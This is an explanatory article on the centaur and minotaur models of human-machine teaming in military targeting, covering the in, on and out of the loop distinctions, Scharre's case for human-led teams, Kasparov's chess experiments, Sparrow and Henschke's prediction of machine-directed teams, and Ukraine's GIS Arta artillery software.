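# Centaur and minotaur models of human-machine teaming in military decision-making

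## What the loops and the two labels mean

In military usage, human-machine teaming means people and computers sharing a task, such as finding targets, defending a base or planning an operation. The centaur and the minotaur are two models of such a team. In a centaur team, named after the creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body, the human decides and the machine supports the human or carries out the decisions. In a minotaur team, named after the creature with a bull's head on a man's body, the machine decides and humans carry out its decisions. People disagree about which model armed forces are building, which they should build, and whether having a human review a machine's work improves the results.

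Part of the disagreement is about words. The 2026 Just Security commentary *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that even "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and that people use terms for what a machine can do interchangeably with terms for what a military allows it to do.

### From finding a target to striking it

The targeting cycle is the sequence of work behind a strike. Suppose an army is looking for rocket launchers. A drone films a wood, and an analyst or a program notices a vehicle under netting. Someone has to identify it, because a fuel lorry or a tractor can look similar from above. Staff fix its position and keep watching in case it moves. They check whether the law and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may shoot) permit an attack, whether civilians or friendly troops are close by, and which weapon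 would do. An authorised officer approves or rejects the strike. If it is approved, a crew or a weapon carries it out. Someone then checks new pictures to see what it hit, and if the launcher is still there, the work starts again. The part from identifying a target to attacking it is also called the "kill chain".

Automation can enter at any of these steps. A decision-support system handles the early ones. It gathers information, makes assessments or recommends actions, and a human accepts or rejects its output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the American Maven Smart System as an example. Maven combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. US Central Command reportedly relied on it in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

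Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets with no further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and hunts for enemy radars by their emissions, arguably fits that description, so the category is older than the current wave of AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the Pentagon's definition covers both weapons supervised by an operator and unsupervised ones.

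A fault in a decision-support system affects a strike only if a person accepts the bad advice, whereas a fault in an autonomous weapon affects it directly unless someone steps in. Decision support works on a far larger scale, though, so this human step doesn't necessarily make it safer. Kahn and colleagues count decision support as a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

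### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a single machine action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person gives an input, such as approving a target. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can approve or stop that action.

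Suppose a base has a radar, a computer and a fast-firing gun that can destroy rockets in the air. The radar detects an object coming down towards the base, perhaps fifteen seconds from impact.

Detection works the same way in all three arrangements. The computer opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position and speed. Anyone at the screen can look at the track, but it continues even if nobody does.

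Next the computer calculates where the object will land, compares its path with those of rockets, shells and aircraft, and labels it a rocket. An operator in or on the loop can check that label against other information, such as a radio call from a returning helicopter, and correct it. If the operator does nothing, the label stands. With the human out of the loop, the label stands even if someone at the base knows it is wrong.

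At the moment of firing the arrangements part:

- **In the loop.** The computer aims the gun, displays a request and waits. The operator can approve or refuse. If the operator does nothing, the gun does not fire.
- **On the loop.** The computer aims the gun and opens fire by itself, possibly after a countdown of a few seconds. The operator can press a stop button. If the operator does nothing, the gun fires.
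- **Out of the loop.** The computer aims and fires. There is no stop button, or no time to reach it, and it makes no difference what the operator does.

After the burst, the radar checks whether the object is still falling. A human in the loop may have to approve a second burst before the gun fires again. A human on the loop can stop the firing, which otherwise continues until the computer registers a hit. If the human is out of the loop, the gun keeps firing until the computer registers a hit, and the human cannot intervene.

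Being in the loop and being on it therefore differ mainly in what happens if the operator freezes. With the operator in the loop, the system holds fire, which saves the crew if the object is the helicopter but lets a rocket land. With the operator on the loop, the system fires, which does no harm if the object is a rocket but kills the helicopter's crew.

The US military has operated a weapon much like this one, the counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), since 2010. According to Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, it can engage targets without supervision, but doctrine keeps a human in the loop by requiring an operator to authorise each engagement, which reduces the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft. Just Security describes a similar arrangement for the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed them as having an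 operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator still makes the final call on whether to attack, which puts the human in the loop. A change of orders could move either weapon from one arrangement to another without any visible change to the machine.

### Where the loop comes from and what it leaves out

The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a repeating cycle in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with the desired value, something acts on the difference, and the sensor measures again. A thermostat runs such a loop without a person, while a driver who watches the speedometer and eases off the pedal is part of one. Systems engineers still use "human in the loop" in roughly this sense. SEBoK's *Human in the loop (glossary)* (2024), an entry in a reference work for the profession, describes it as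 a principle of resilient design under which a system includes a human wherever the task needs human cognition.

For weapons, the loop terms are used more in academic and public debate than in official policy. Shortly before the Pentagon revised its directive on weapon autonomy in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that "human in the loop" never appears in US defence policy. The directive classes weapons as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous or autonomous, which correspond roughly to having a human in, on or out of the loop.

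The loop terms fit semi-autonomous weapons least well. Such a weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, but the operator may select a "specific target group" and leave the choice of individual targets to the weapon. In an example from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. The formation scatters to find cover before the drones arrive, and it is uncertain whether the swarm may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. A person approved the attack on the formation, but "in the loop" poorly describes that person's control over which tanks the drones attack after it scatters.

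A broader complaint is that the loop terms cover only the end of the process. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that they direct attention to what an operator can do after activating a weapon and away from the human choices of when, where and how to use it. By the time the radar at the base detects a rocket, people have already decided where to put the gun, what airspace it covers, which objects its computer should class as threats and how certain the computer must be before it acts. A decision-support system adds more of these choices, such as what data it uses and what it leaves off the list. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, an officer who was the Air Force's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, as saying that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

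Deveraux would draw the loop around everything from design to use, so that no weapon could ever count as outside human control. This helps accountability, because a commander who launches an autonomous weapon cannot then disown what it does. The drawback is that the term would apply to every weapon and so could not distinguish one from another. Whether somebody at the base can stop the gun still matters a great deal to the helicopter crew. The narrow loop terms remain useful for describing that, provided nobody takes them to describe who is in charge overall.

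### Centaur and minotaur

The two labels concern who sets goals and gives directions in a team. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive, introduced "centaur warfighting" for teams in which a human directs machines and each side contributes what it does best. He took the image from chess. The US Army War College's *AI* (2023), a recorded conversation with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, traces it to the mixed human-computer teams that Garry Kasparov promoted after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in the 1990s. Sparrow and Adam Henschke offered the minotaur as a rival image because they expect machines to direct humans in many kinds of combat.

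A centaur does not require a human in the loop. Scharre's own examples include humans on the loop, and Sparrow and Henschke read him as allowing for more distant supervision still. An earlier War on the Rocks article has humans in command "at the mission level" without performing every task by hand. Nor does a minotaur require that humans be out of the loop. The loops and the labels vary independently, and all six combinations are possible:

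| | Human sets goals and directs (centaur) | Machine sets goals and directs (minotaur) |
|---|---|---|
| **In the loop** | A commander names the targets to look for; software finds them; an officer approves each attack. | Software chooses the targets and the order of attack; an officer approves each one and almost never refuses. |
| **On the loop** | A captain orders the defence of a ship; the gun fires by itself and an operator can stop it. | Software assigns targets to gun crews; an officer watches and can cancel a mission. |
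| **Out of the loop** | A commander sends a drone to destroy any radar in a given area and cannot recall it. | Software picks targets, aims and fires; humans carry and load the shells. |

Few real teams will match a cell exactly. A 2024 UK Government paper on command describes a continuum from human-only to machine-only decisions. In the middle, humans supply the context, goals and constraints, and machines process the data and generate recommendations. This arrangement is nominally a centaur, but whether it works as one depends largely on how much of the decision the recommendation has already settled.

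Suppose a program analyzes a day of drone footage and intercepted calls and gives an officer a ranked list of forty targets, each with a suggested weapon and time. She reads every entry and approves or rejects it, and no strike goes ahead without her approval. This system clearly has a human in the loop, but people disagree about whether the team is a centaur, with her as its head, or a minotaur, with her as its hands.

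Those who would call the team a centaur can point to her authority to reject all forty targets. Her superiors also decided what the operation is for and set the rules for the program, and people are responsible for a wrongful strike. Those who would call it a minotaur can point out that the program selected the forty targets from the thousands of possibilities it examined, and set their order and the evidence she would consider. She has hardly any power to propose alternatives, and she is never shown a forty-first target or the option of waiting a day.

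Sparrow and Henschke classify a team by how it works in practice. If the human in the loop is unlikely to contradict the machine, they write, the team is a minotaur, and they suspect that C-RAM is one. Scharre had presented C-RAM as a model centaur, so the same gun, operated in the same way, has been given both labels. The demand for meaningful human control reflects a similar worry. It requires that humans have enough information, time and power to make a real decision about the use of force. According to Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at a US Army laboratory, one of its two basic premises is that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not an acceptable level of control.

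In practice, though, an officer's approval rate alone shows very little about how carefully she reviews targets. If thirty-nine of the forty targets are sound, a careful officer and one who reads nothing will approve almost the same number. To tell them apart, one would need to know what each does with the unsound target.

The other source of disagreement is where to draw the boundary of the team. Sparrow and Henschke imagine an AI that leads an infantry squad under a human officer. Within the squad, a machine directs humans, but if the team includes the officer, a human directs that machine. They accept that the label depends on the level of analysis and that the contrast is "undoubtedly overdrawn". They keep it because the soldiers in the squad take their directions from a machine either way.

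### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong guidance. For example, the computer at the base labels the returning helicopter a rocket, and the operator approves the shot despite having heard the helicopter's radio call. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The computer might filter out a slow, small drone as a bird, and the operator does nothing because no alarm has sounded, despite seeing the drone clearly on a camera.

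Deferring to a machine is sensible when the machine is nearly always right and the person has no better information. We can call it a bias only if we know how reliable the machine is at this task under these conditions, and what else the person could have known. The approval rate of the officer with the forty targets doesn't show either.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice even when the evidence favours following it. An operator who saw the radar misidentify birds as a drone last week may ignore a correct warning today. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

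Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias and aversion as distinct. A person with strong automation bias toward a system can't also be averse to it, but a person without that bias may simply trust the system about as much as it deserves. Human oversight here means any arrangement in which a person reviews, approves, supervises or can override a machine. Aversion complicates the case for oversight because a person with the power to correct a machine's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right.

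## The centaur view: humans should lead and machines assist

Paul Scharre has made the most influential case for putting a human at the head of the team. He is a former US Army Ranger who moved from the Pentagon to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) is mainly about what happens when a weapon that picks its own targets goes wrong and what could stop it, but it includes a chapter on "centaur warfighting". That year he also wrote a law journal article subtitled "The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation". CNAS (2018) presented his book *Army of None* as partly about the challenges that "centaur warfighters" might face.

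### Why Scharre thinks the choice is false

Scharre thinks a military can avoid choosing between human weaknesses and machine weaknesses because humans and machines go wrong in different situations. Automation is fast, precise and reliable, and *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (Scharre, 2015) recommends it above all for repetitive tasks in fairly structured settings. It is also "brittle": it can outperform people in the conditions its designers planned for but fail badly in others. An autonomous weapon does what its program prescribes, while people, though slower and less consistent, can handle ambiguity and situations that nobody foresaw. Soldiers may well dismiss a radio order to attack friendly forces as an enemy trick. If a target's coordinates turn out to be their own base, they will probably assume that somebody made a mistake.

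Different weaknesses don't guarantee a good team, though. For the pair to do better than either partner alone, someone has to recognise which of them is right in a given case. An officer who can't tell the machine's good advice from its bad advice adds nothing by being more flexible. Scharre writes that operators need training that makes them exercise judgement and a culture that stresses human responsibility, and that without these the human is in the loop "in name only". His case for the centaur therefore depends on armed forces providing both.

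He also argues that human control can limit how far a failure spreads. If tests showed that a weapon had a one in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft in each encounter, a commander might reasonably call it safe. But two million encounters at those odds would mean about 200 such attacks, and potential encounters between friendly aircraft and the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq numbered in the millions. Scharre says humans in the loop failed to prevent the Patriot from shooting down friendly planes in 2003, but could halt it once they saw something was wrong. A fully autonomous version with the same fault might have kept firing until it ran out of missiles.

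Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes, and automated trading at least worsened the fall. American regulators responded with measures including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. Nobody can halt a war this way, so Scharre wants the operator to act as the circuit breaker. If each attack needs a person's approval, a fault in one isn't automatically repeated in the next. An operator who is no better than the machine at identifying targets can still help by noticing its errors after the first one or two.

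### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

Scharre distinguishes three jobs that "human in the loop" can refer to. An essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target reliably. A moral agent judges whether force is appropriate, for instance whether destroying the target is worth the likely harm to civilians. A fail-safe watches the weapon and stops or redirects it if it malfunctions or circumstances change.

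On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, one American crew acted as essential operators, moral agents and fail-safes within a few seconds. One of two F-15Es sent to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia launched an AGM-130, which a crew member steers using the picture from an infrared sensor in its nose, towards coordinates from the air operations centre. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, they steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no radar that anyone could positively identify. The crew were essential operators because they had to steer the weapon, moral agents because they judged that the target did not justify hitting a church, and fail-safes because they called off the attack when the facts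 differed from the plan.

Automation can take over one of these jobs and leave the others. A satellite-guided bomb steers itself, but a crew that can see the target area and abort the strike while the bomb is in flight can still act as moral agents and fail-safes. In a hospital, life-support machines do the essential work of keeping a patient alive, while people make the moral decision whether to continue treatment. On an airliner, automation does most of the flying and the pilots serve largely as a fail-safe.

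Scharre would readily automate the essential operator's job, since machines may do it more accurately, but he expects the other two jobs to be far harder to automate. The Stanford News article *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports an example he uses for moral judgement. While he was serving in Afghanistan, enemy fighters sent a young girl to scout his team's position. Scouting arguably made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team considered shooting her. A robot that followed the rules to the letter would have fired. A programmer could add a rule about children, but Scharre doubts that anyone could write down all such rules in advance.

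When many missiles arrive at once, people can't approve every shot in time. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that could run with a human on the loop instead. He considers these defences riskier than weapons with a human in the loop, but the risk is easier to contain because the crews are close by. Wires connect the crews to the weapon, so they don't depend on a radio link, and they can physically disable the weapon if it malfunctions.

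A drone deep in enemy territory is a harder case because the enemy may jam its link to the controller. Scharre describes three policies for this case. The drone could attack only targets that a person has already approved, it could also be allowed to shoot back in self-defence, or it could go further and hunt for new targets on its own. He sees some value in limited self-defence. He is less convinced that armed forces need drones that hunt without a link, since controllers in nearby vehicles could often keep a short-range connection. He is especially sceptical about autonomous weapons that attack people. Soldiers on foot move slowly compared with missiles, so a defender loses little by waiting for approval.

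### The Third Offset Strategy

In American defence planning, an offset strategy uses technology to make up for an opponent's advantages. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to counter the much larger Soviet armies in Europe, and from the 1970s it invested in precision weapons and other technology for the same purpose. Robert Work, who had led CNAS before he became deputy secretary of defense in 2014, wanted a third offset, aimed at China and Russia. He expected much of it to come from AI and autonomy.

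In London in September 2015, Work announced that the strategy would rest on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming", according to Defense News' *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy* (2015). Two months later, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, he described teaming troops with machines as the department's best new idea for keeping its advantage, Pellerin (2015) reported for the Pentagon's news service. Freedberg (2015), in *Centaur Army*, noted that chess players already called such a team a centaur. Two days after the speech, Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, wrote that hybrid teams were the best in chess and that "they will be the best in combat as well".

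The strategy covered more than humans directing machines. Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset Foster Innovation for the Force of the Future* lists Work's five areas of focus as learning machines, human-machine collaboration, aids such as exoskeletons, combat teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, and better autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons fit the centaur model only in the broad sense that allows for a human out of the loop. Still, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Work said in a 2016 speech that the whole effort aimed to enhance and accelerate human control of forces, and that the Pentagon was not trying to build Skynet, the machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films.

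The idea outlasted Work's time in office. In *Your Grandfather's Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, Macak and Jensen (2017) described the strategy's various kinds of teaming as forms of centaur, and the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted much of Work's thinking. Sparrow and Henschke write that the examples in the services' plans for uncrewed systems make clear that the planners had centaurs in mind, although "teaming" could in principle mean that a machine leads.

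### Kasparov's experiments

Work supported his case with chess. At the Reagan forum he cited Garry Kasparov's 1997 defeat by IBM's Deep Blue and then, according to Pellerin's report, a 2005 tournament that seemed to contradict the lesson of that defeat. In an earlier speech at the Army War College, he had drawn on *Average Is Over*, by the economist and chess player Tyler Cowen. *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College* reports that he concluded from the book that a person and a machine together always beat a machine alone, and that he named his vision of future fighting "free-play combat" after chess played by such teams.

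In June 1998, Kasparov, then world champion, played Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria in León, Spain, in a format he called "advanced chess". Each player had a computer with a chess program and a database of past games. The match ended 3–3, whereas a month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. Kasparov wrote in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books* that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match was too short to measure that effect precisely. No program played on its own, so the match also couldn't show whether a player with a computer was better than the computer alone.

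A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. The entrants included several grandmasters working with computers, and Hydra, a supercomputer designed for chess. Kasparov wrote that teams of humans and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and that Hydra was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. By Kasparov's account, their skill at directing their programs to examine positions deeply offset the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other entrants' more powerful machines.

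Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer and, more surprisingly to him, a strong player with a machine and a worse process. One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, and nobody reran it with the same players and different methods. But the grandmasters had the expertise and still lost. If Kasparov was right about why, this suggests that giving an experienced commander a good machine isn't enough. Someone also has to work out when to question the machine, what to ask it and how to compare its answers with those of another machine.

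Macak and Jensen recount an episode from the Second World War that also shows how much depends on the organisation around a machine. In 1944 the US Navy sent 50 explosive-carrying drones to the Pacific, with controllers in crewed aircraft six to eight miles from the targets. In about a month of strikes, 29 of 46 drones hit their targets, but the Navy cancelled the programme. Commanders in the theatre had heard little about what the drones could do before the drones arrived, and had no time to experiment with them.

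### What happened as chess programs improved

The human's contribution to chess was already in doubt when Work adopted the analogy. In November 2013, the year *Average Is Over* came out, Cowen published a blog post whose title suggested that a turning point in freestyle chess might be near. Scharre cited the post in his 2016 report. He maintained in the main text that centaur chess produces better games than humans or AI alone, but added in a footnote that with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected that limit to lengthen as computers improved, until the human added nothing however much time there was. He also compared fast chess to defence against massed rockets and missiles, where attacks can come too quickly for human operators.

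By 2023 Scharre thought that point had arrived. In the US Army War College conversation with Robert Sparrow, he said that human-machine teams had been the best chess players for a time but no longer were, and that in chess "the human just gets in the way". He also said Kasparov had changed his own model after studying AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Kasparov now compares the human to a shepherd, who chooses the right AI system for a job and leaves the work to it. A person in that role in the military would choose the system and its mission, which is far less than the Kosovo crew did.

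If human judgement still adds much to a computer's play, it should show most clearly in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and the international federation allows them to use computers. But by the early 2020s, players were drawing almost every game in the world championship finals. A person may still contribute by choosing an opening or deciding which lines the computer should examine for longer, but programs now defend so well that this rarely produces a win. It is therefore hard to tell from the results whether one human is contributing more than another.

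### How far the comparison with war holds

Chess is easier for a machine because the rules don't change during a game, both players see the whole board, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Fixed rules let a program practice by playing itself millions of times, and each practice game is a real game of chess. A simulated battle is only as good as its designers' guesses about weapons, terrain and the enemy, who is free to do something they left out. A chess program is also given the identity and position of every piece, whereas the Kosovo crew had coordinates for a radar and found a church. And because chess has a clear score, a program can learn which moves lead to victory. A commander has no such score for deciding how much harm to civilians destroying a radar would justify, or whether winning a battle will make the war harder to end.

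Defenders of the centaur model think these differences strengthen their case. If machines overtook humans in chess because it is a closed game with a clear score, war should be much harder for them, and human judgement should remain valuable there for longer. Scharre similarly said in the US Army War College conversation that war allows far more possibilities than a board game and that an adversary can do many more "clever, nefarious things".

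William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Blair Wilcox, who teach at the Army War College, defend a narrower version of the centaur view in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. They accept that humans add little in very fast chess and expect the pace of combat to push fighting units towards the minotaur, which they say may be appropriate at that level. They want humans to lead where senior commanders and political leaders decide whether to start a war, what it should achieve and how to end it, because these decisions raise moral questions that data can't fully measure. This position is easier to defend than human leadership at every level, but it gives up human leadership in many of the decisions for which Scharre developed his three roles, because those decisions concern individual attacks and many are tactical.

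Emphasising the differences between war and chess also weakens the case for the centaur view. In 2015 its supporters could cite tournaments that human-machine teams had won, but if war is too unlike chess for the teams' later defeats to be relevant, those victories aren't relevant either. Supporters then need evidence from war or from tasks that resemble it more closely. They can't assume that the team has an advantage, since a meta-analysis of experiments found that human-AI teams on average did worse than the better partner alone.

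Critics reply that the differences may only delay what happened in chess. Hidden information has already proved less of an obstacle than it once seemed. In the US Army War College conversation, Scharre himself listed poker and *StarCraft II*, in which players can't see everything their opponents have, among the games where AI had reached human or superhuman level. He had also qualified his 2015 claim about brittle machines, writing that autonomous systems would have serious limits "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks. Those advances followed, and by 2023 he was describing how well the language model GPT-4 did on the bar exam and admitting that recent progress had surprised him. AI developers have since released far more capable models.

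Sparrow was similarly surprised. He said that a few years earlier he would have expected AI to take another 30 years to write good philosophy essays, and that ChatGPT now wrote better ones than many of his students. He and Adam Henschke also argue that a machine may not need general judgement about war to choose targets well. They write that in some areas every enemy submarine or tank may be a lawful target, and that existing AI can tell these apart from civilian objects. Sparrow also doubts that generals would keep their skills if machines made the decisions in real wars. This evidence doesn't show how a machine would cope with an enemy who is actively trying to deceive it, since exams and essays don't test that. But it makes it risky to base the centaur model on a list of things that machines can't yet do.

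It would also be harder in war than in chess to tell whether the human was still helping. Chess players could find out from the results of thousands of games, but armed forces fight few wars and may never learn whether a target an officer rejected was genuine.

Chess is a poor guide to the fail-safe role for another reason. A player who distrusts the program's move has to find a better one, because the rules require a move. An operator who distrusts a weapon's choice of target can often just hold fire, which takes suspicion but not superior skill. So a human fail-safe could remain useful in war long after human advice stopped helping in chess, but only when waiting carries little risk, which is not the case for a base under rocket fire.

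The human's role as moral agent has no counterpart in chess, and it is the part of Scharre's case that depends least on what machines can do. In *What degree of human involvement should there be* (Scharre and Sauer, 2021), Frank Sauer interviews Scharre about how to set limits on autonomy when nobody knows how good the technology will become. Scharre proposes assuming that robots could do anything people wanted, and then asking which lethal decisions humans should still make and why. Two years later, in the US Army War College conversation, he called decisions about the use of force the essence of the military profession. He added that some of the people he had met who were most conservative about autonomy were military professionals who didn't want to give up their tasks, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes for reasons he found "a little bit stubborn and pigheaded".

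## The minotaur view: machines will direct and humans carry out

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, thinks military people like the centaur model partly because it reassures them. In the US Army War College conversation with Scharre, he said it lets them believe they will stay in charge while robots do the "grunt work". Sparrow and Adam Henschke, a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, expect the reverse in much of land and naval warfare, with software choosing the targets and setting the priorities while people do the lifting, loading and fighting.

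Their 2023 article is mainly a prediction. They think AI does mental work better than robots do physical work, so people will stay in the team but in a subordinate role. Faster combat gives an advantage to forces that leave decisions to machines, and people tend to defer to a machine that has proved reliable. They argue that people will eventually treat the machine's advice as orders, even if nobody formally puts it in command.

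### Why the machine would be the head

Early AI researchers expected machines to struggle with whatever humans find difficult. In the funding application for the Dartmouth workshop, which historians usually treat as the start of the field, the organisers thought a small group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. Those problems took much longer, but Sparrow and Henschke point out that seeing, walking and handling objects turned out to be harder still. Children and animals do these things so easily that nobody had thought they required intelligence. In a podcast about the article, they gave the example of office cleaning. Software can work out which rooms need cleaning and assign the cleaners, but a person has to empty the bins.

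War on land involves a lot of physical work that, like emptying the bins, is hard for machines. A soldier crossing a muddy field judges where to step, what will hide her and where the other units are, mostly without thinking about it. People also have to position ammunition, dig defences and clear buildings. On a ship, they load the weapons and service the engines, while existing or near-future AI could pick the route, run the air defences and decide which target to attack first. The authors think observers missed this contrast between physical work and decision-making because the best-known military robots are drones, which meet few obstacles in the air and don't have to pick anything up.

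The speed of combat also favors letting machines direct. Thomas Adams argued in the Army War College's journal in 2001 that as combat got faster, armed forces would have little choice but to leave many decisions to computers. Sparrow and Henschke agree. They think the best way to act before the enemy can respond is to let a computer allocate targets or even aim and fire. If that works, a force that keeps too many decisions for humans will struggle against one that doesn't. They fear an arms race in which each side hands more decisions to machines because it expects the other to do so.

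To show how deference would grow, the authors use a headset that the US Army was developing from Microsoft's HoloLens, which lays tactical data over what a soldier sees. In 2022 the Army asked companies about adding software to detect targets, make "AI tactical predictions" and act as a "digital battlefield assistant". Suppose such an assistant marks a figure in a doorway as a threat. The soldier can see one street, while the assistant combines feeds from drones, satellites and other soldiers' cameras. If its warnings have usually been right, she has little reason to trust her own impression over this one, and ignoring it may endanger her squad. Experiments on automation bias offer some evidence of how often people defer in this way. The authors expect the advice to acquire "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders", so that soldiers spend most of their time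 pursuing goals an AI has set.

### From warehouses to generals

Sparrow and Henschke's main civilian example is Amazon's warehouses. Algorithms decide which goods to ship and how, and a handheld device tells each worker what to collect and where. The software assigns goods to whatever locations will save collecting time, rather than to fixed places, so workers couldn't find anything without it. In some warehouses, robots now bring the bins to a table, and a person only has to lift out the item and pack it. In long-haul trucking, too, software assigns loads and routes, sensors report the driver's speed and performance, and some systems impose penalties automatically. Sparrow and Henschke say machine-directed teams have spread mostly because they are easier to build than the alternatives, but also because they reduce road deaths, though they give no figures for that.

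These examples show that people will work under a machine's direction and that companies can profit from it. They are weaker evidence that the machine is in charge. Amazon's managers decide what the warehouse is for and what happens to a worker who ignores the device, and workers follow its instructions largely because they need the job. The software also has a nearly complete record of the stock. No army has a comparable record of the enemy's tanks, so a system that directs people well in a warehouse may direct them badly in a battle.

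The most extreme example is an AI general. The authors think that machines would already command better than people if war were only moving units on a screen, but that simulations are still too crude to prepare machines for real battles. They call an AI general "not yet feasible" but less far-fetched than it seems.

Sparrow doesn't want machines to take over everything at that level. He told Scharre that letting one decide to start a war was "a hard line" for him. A year after the article, in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a discussion with Henschke and the Army War College's Paul Lushenko, he said that an order such as "win this war" was not the right level of decision to give an AI. Henschke, however, said in the same discussion that the article predicted AI would mostly make strategic decisions and would less often decide whether to kill someone. That is hard to reconcile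 with the article's examples, most of which are gun crews, infantry squads and ships' weapons. The case for machine direction is also much stronger in those settings, because the tasks are narrower and there is less time.

### Ukraine's "Uber for artillery"

Sparrow and Henschke's best wartime example is artillery. It takes several people to tow a gun into place, set it up and load it, but software can track and prioritise targets. They call it minotaur warfighting when people carry and load weapons that are then "aimed and fired at targets chosen by machines". They add that Ukraine has reportedly taken significant steps in this direction, and cite a *Times* report from May 2022 on the "Uber-style" technology used to destroy a Russian battalion.

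That technology is a program called GIS Arta. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) traces it to Yaroslav Sherstyuk, a Ukrainian artillery officer and self-taught programmer who had earlier written ArtOS, an app for calculating how to aim a gun. GIS Arta receives reports from drones, observers with mobile phones, satellites and radars that locate enemy guns. *GIS for the Armed Forces of Ukraine* (Kobzan, 2022) also lists intelligence from the United States and other NATO countries. The program turns this information into coordinates on a shared map.

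A user then selects a target by touching the screen. Artillery batteries have already marked themselves as available, much as Uber drivers do, and the program compares their positions and range with the location and type of the target. It also takes ammunition into account, so it might propose a mortar team for soldiers in the open and a heavier gun for a vehicle. It can direct several guns in different places at the same target. The crews fire and move on before the Russians can shoot back.

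According to Kobzan, a Ukrainian academic who was serving in the armed forces, preparing to fire usually takes 20 minutes, and GIS Arta cuts the processing time to between 30 and 45 seconds. He takes the shorter figure from a 2015 profile of Sherstyuk, so it is better evidence of what the system could do at its best than of how fast batteries usually fired in the war that began in 2022.

It is less clear who decides which battery fires. Kobzan writes that the program selects the weapon and sends it the coordinates. New America describes the program both as assigning missions and as highlighting the batteries within range, which sounds more like a suggestion. *Ukraine Conflict*, a magazine article on the technology of the war, says that it distributes "requests for fire support", and a battery can presumably turn down a request. According to the product page for the older ArtOS software, the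 gun commander's tablet, *Terminal GC*, receives its commands from the senior battery officer's tablet. If units using GIS Arta kept that arrangement, an officer could still stop a mission before it reached the crew.

By these accounts, GIS Arta doesn't meet the authors' definition, because a person chooses the target and the software only matches it with a gun. The phrase "allocate targets" blurs the two jobs. Assigning targets to batteries is mostly a problem of distance, ammunition and time, which computers handle well. The machine would head the team if it decided that a vehicle under some trees was an enemy launcher and worth attacking.

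Software has taken over work that officers with maps and radios used to do, but the gun crew may not notice much difference. They receive coordinates for something they can't see and have seconds to act, and gun crews have fired at unseen targets on other people's instructions for more than a century. The crew's experience is therefore a poor guide to whether a human or a machine is in charge.

Speaking about Uber, Sparrow told Scharre that people had imagined ordering robot taxis about, but had ended up with algorithms telling human drivers where to go. The driver takes directions from a machine, but the passenger chose the destination and people run the company. Similarly, the battery takes directions from GIS Arta, but somebody else picked the target. Sparrow accepts this, in line with the article's concession that the label depends on where the team's boundary is drawn. GIS Arta is arguably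 a minotaur if the team is only the software and the guns, but it is a centaur if the team includes the person who touched the screen.

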